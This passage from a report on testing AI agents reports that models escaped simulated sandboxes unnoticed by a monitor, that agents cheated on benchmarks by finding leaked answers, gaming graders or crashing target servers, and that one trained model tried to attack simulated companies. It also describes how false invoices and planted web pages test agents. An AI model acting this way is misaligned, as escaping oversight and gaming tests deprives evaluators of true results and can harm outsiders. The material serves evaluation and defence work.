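Most of the tests in earlier sections are less exposed to this problem. A filter that scores an injection at 0.35 in a test will give the same text the same score after release if the software and its settings stay the same. Its test results can still mislead if attackers later write different texts, but the filter cannot behave differently because it is being tested. The same is true of a payment cap enforced by ordinary code.

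An agent that reads email is somewhere in between. If the test invoice comes from "Example Supplier Ltd" and asks for payment to "attacker account", a capable model may be more careful than it would be with a plausible invoice. The measured attack success rate would then be too low. A filter that is itself a general-purpose model could have the same problem.

Telling a model to misbehave removes some of the uncertainty, because the test then measures ability instead of inclination. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site technology desk 凤凰网科技. The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model refused. Counting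 those as failures to escape would reduce the figure to about 16%. The lower figure is relevant only if the model would refuse just as often outside the test, which again depends on its inclination.

### Solving the test instead of the task

A system can also exploit flaws in the test itself, whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, the US government centre that ran the hijacking tests, used an AI tool to search the centre's past transcripts for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended.

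| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of logs in which cheating succeeded, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security exercises) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

In the last row, agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The 4.8% has to be compared with the agent's score. If an agent solved 20% of such tasks, nearly a quarter of its successes would be false.

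If either side cheats in a test with a simulated attacker, the result will be wrong. Cheating by the attacker makes the system look weaker than it is, and cheating by the system makes it look stronger. Suppose the invoice company's attacking program earns points when the fraudster's simulated balance rises. If the program edits the file that stores that balance, the company will spend time repairing a payment system that nobody has broken. If the checker finds a file listing which test invoices are false, it will reject them all, and the company will release a checker that can't recognise fraud. The second mistake is more dangerous and harder to notice, since testers are more likely to investigate an unexpected failure than a perfect score.

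Hamin and Edelman recommend reading transcripts with the help of AI tools, closing loopholes in the tasks, stating clearly what is forbidden, and agreeing on what agents may use in each benchmark. Cutting off internet access also helps, because some agents had looked up walkthroughs and answers online.

### Real search results with one false page

Isolation prevents some cheating and protects outsiders, but it also makes a test less like real use and easier for the system to recognise. A sealed environment may contain invented companies, websites that never change and correspondents who never reply. Testers searching for near collisions between aircraft could score how likely each pilot's movements were, but testers of an email agent rarely have a statistical model of a normal inbox.

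Live testing would solve that problem, but it could expose other people to the attack. To find out whether an AI search agent believes false web pages, for instance, a tester could publish some and push them up the search rankings. In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue against this because ordinary users might find the pages too, and because manipulating real rankings is expensive. Instead, the agent runs a real search, and they add one false website, written by a language model, to the results it receives. The other results are real, and nobody outside the test sees the false page.

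The team produced 300 test cases and ran 17 language models in three types of search agent. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a simple set-up that passes search results straight to the model. Before accepting a case, the team checked that a baseline agent gave the unsafe answer with the false page but not without it. This check excludes cases that no agent could fail, which would make every agent look safe. But it also selects cases where the attack has already worked once, so the success rates are probably higher than for a random sample of false pages.

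The rates may also understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. Each false page is the same for every agent, appears only in the first search and does not change when it fails, so the attacks are fixed. Dong and colleagues say they aim to characterise the lower bound of an agent's safety, but an attacker who tailored the page to the agent could push safety lower still. They also acknowledge that they had to leave out proprietary search agents, because the method requires control of the search tool. Only the developers of those products could test them in this way.

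Real observations can show how often an agent meets an unreliable page, while simulation tests what may happen when it does. Dong and colleagues found that 380 of 8,933 highly ranked results for typical queries (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. If such sites were spread independently, about a third of searches that return ten results would include at least one. In a further check on 1,000 health questions, switching on real search changed the agent's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards risky or unproven treatments.

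Some experiments can be run responsibly only in simulation, without a live internet connection. In one, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, then gave it tasks in which another language model generated the response to every action. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic now works with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

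The invoice company could use Dong and colleagues' method by copying a real day's inbox into a sealed environment and adding one false invoice. The agents would see genuine suppliers, ordinary amounts and the usual untidy correspondence, with few signs of a test. But the environment would hold real bank details, so a leak would do more damage than one from an inbox of invented companies.
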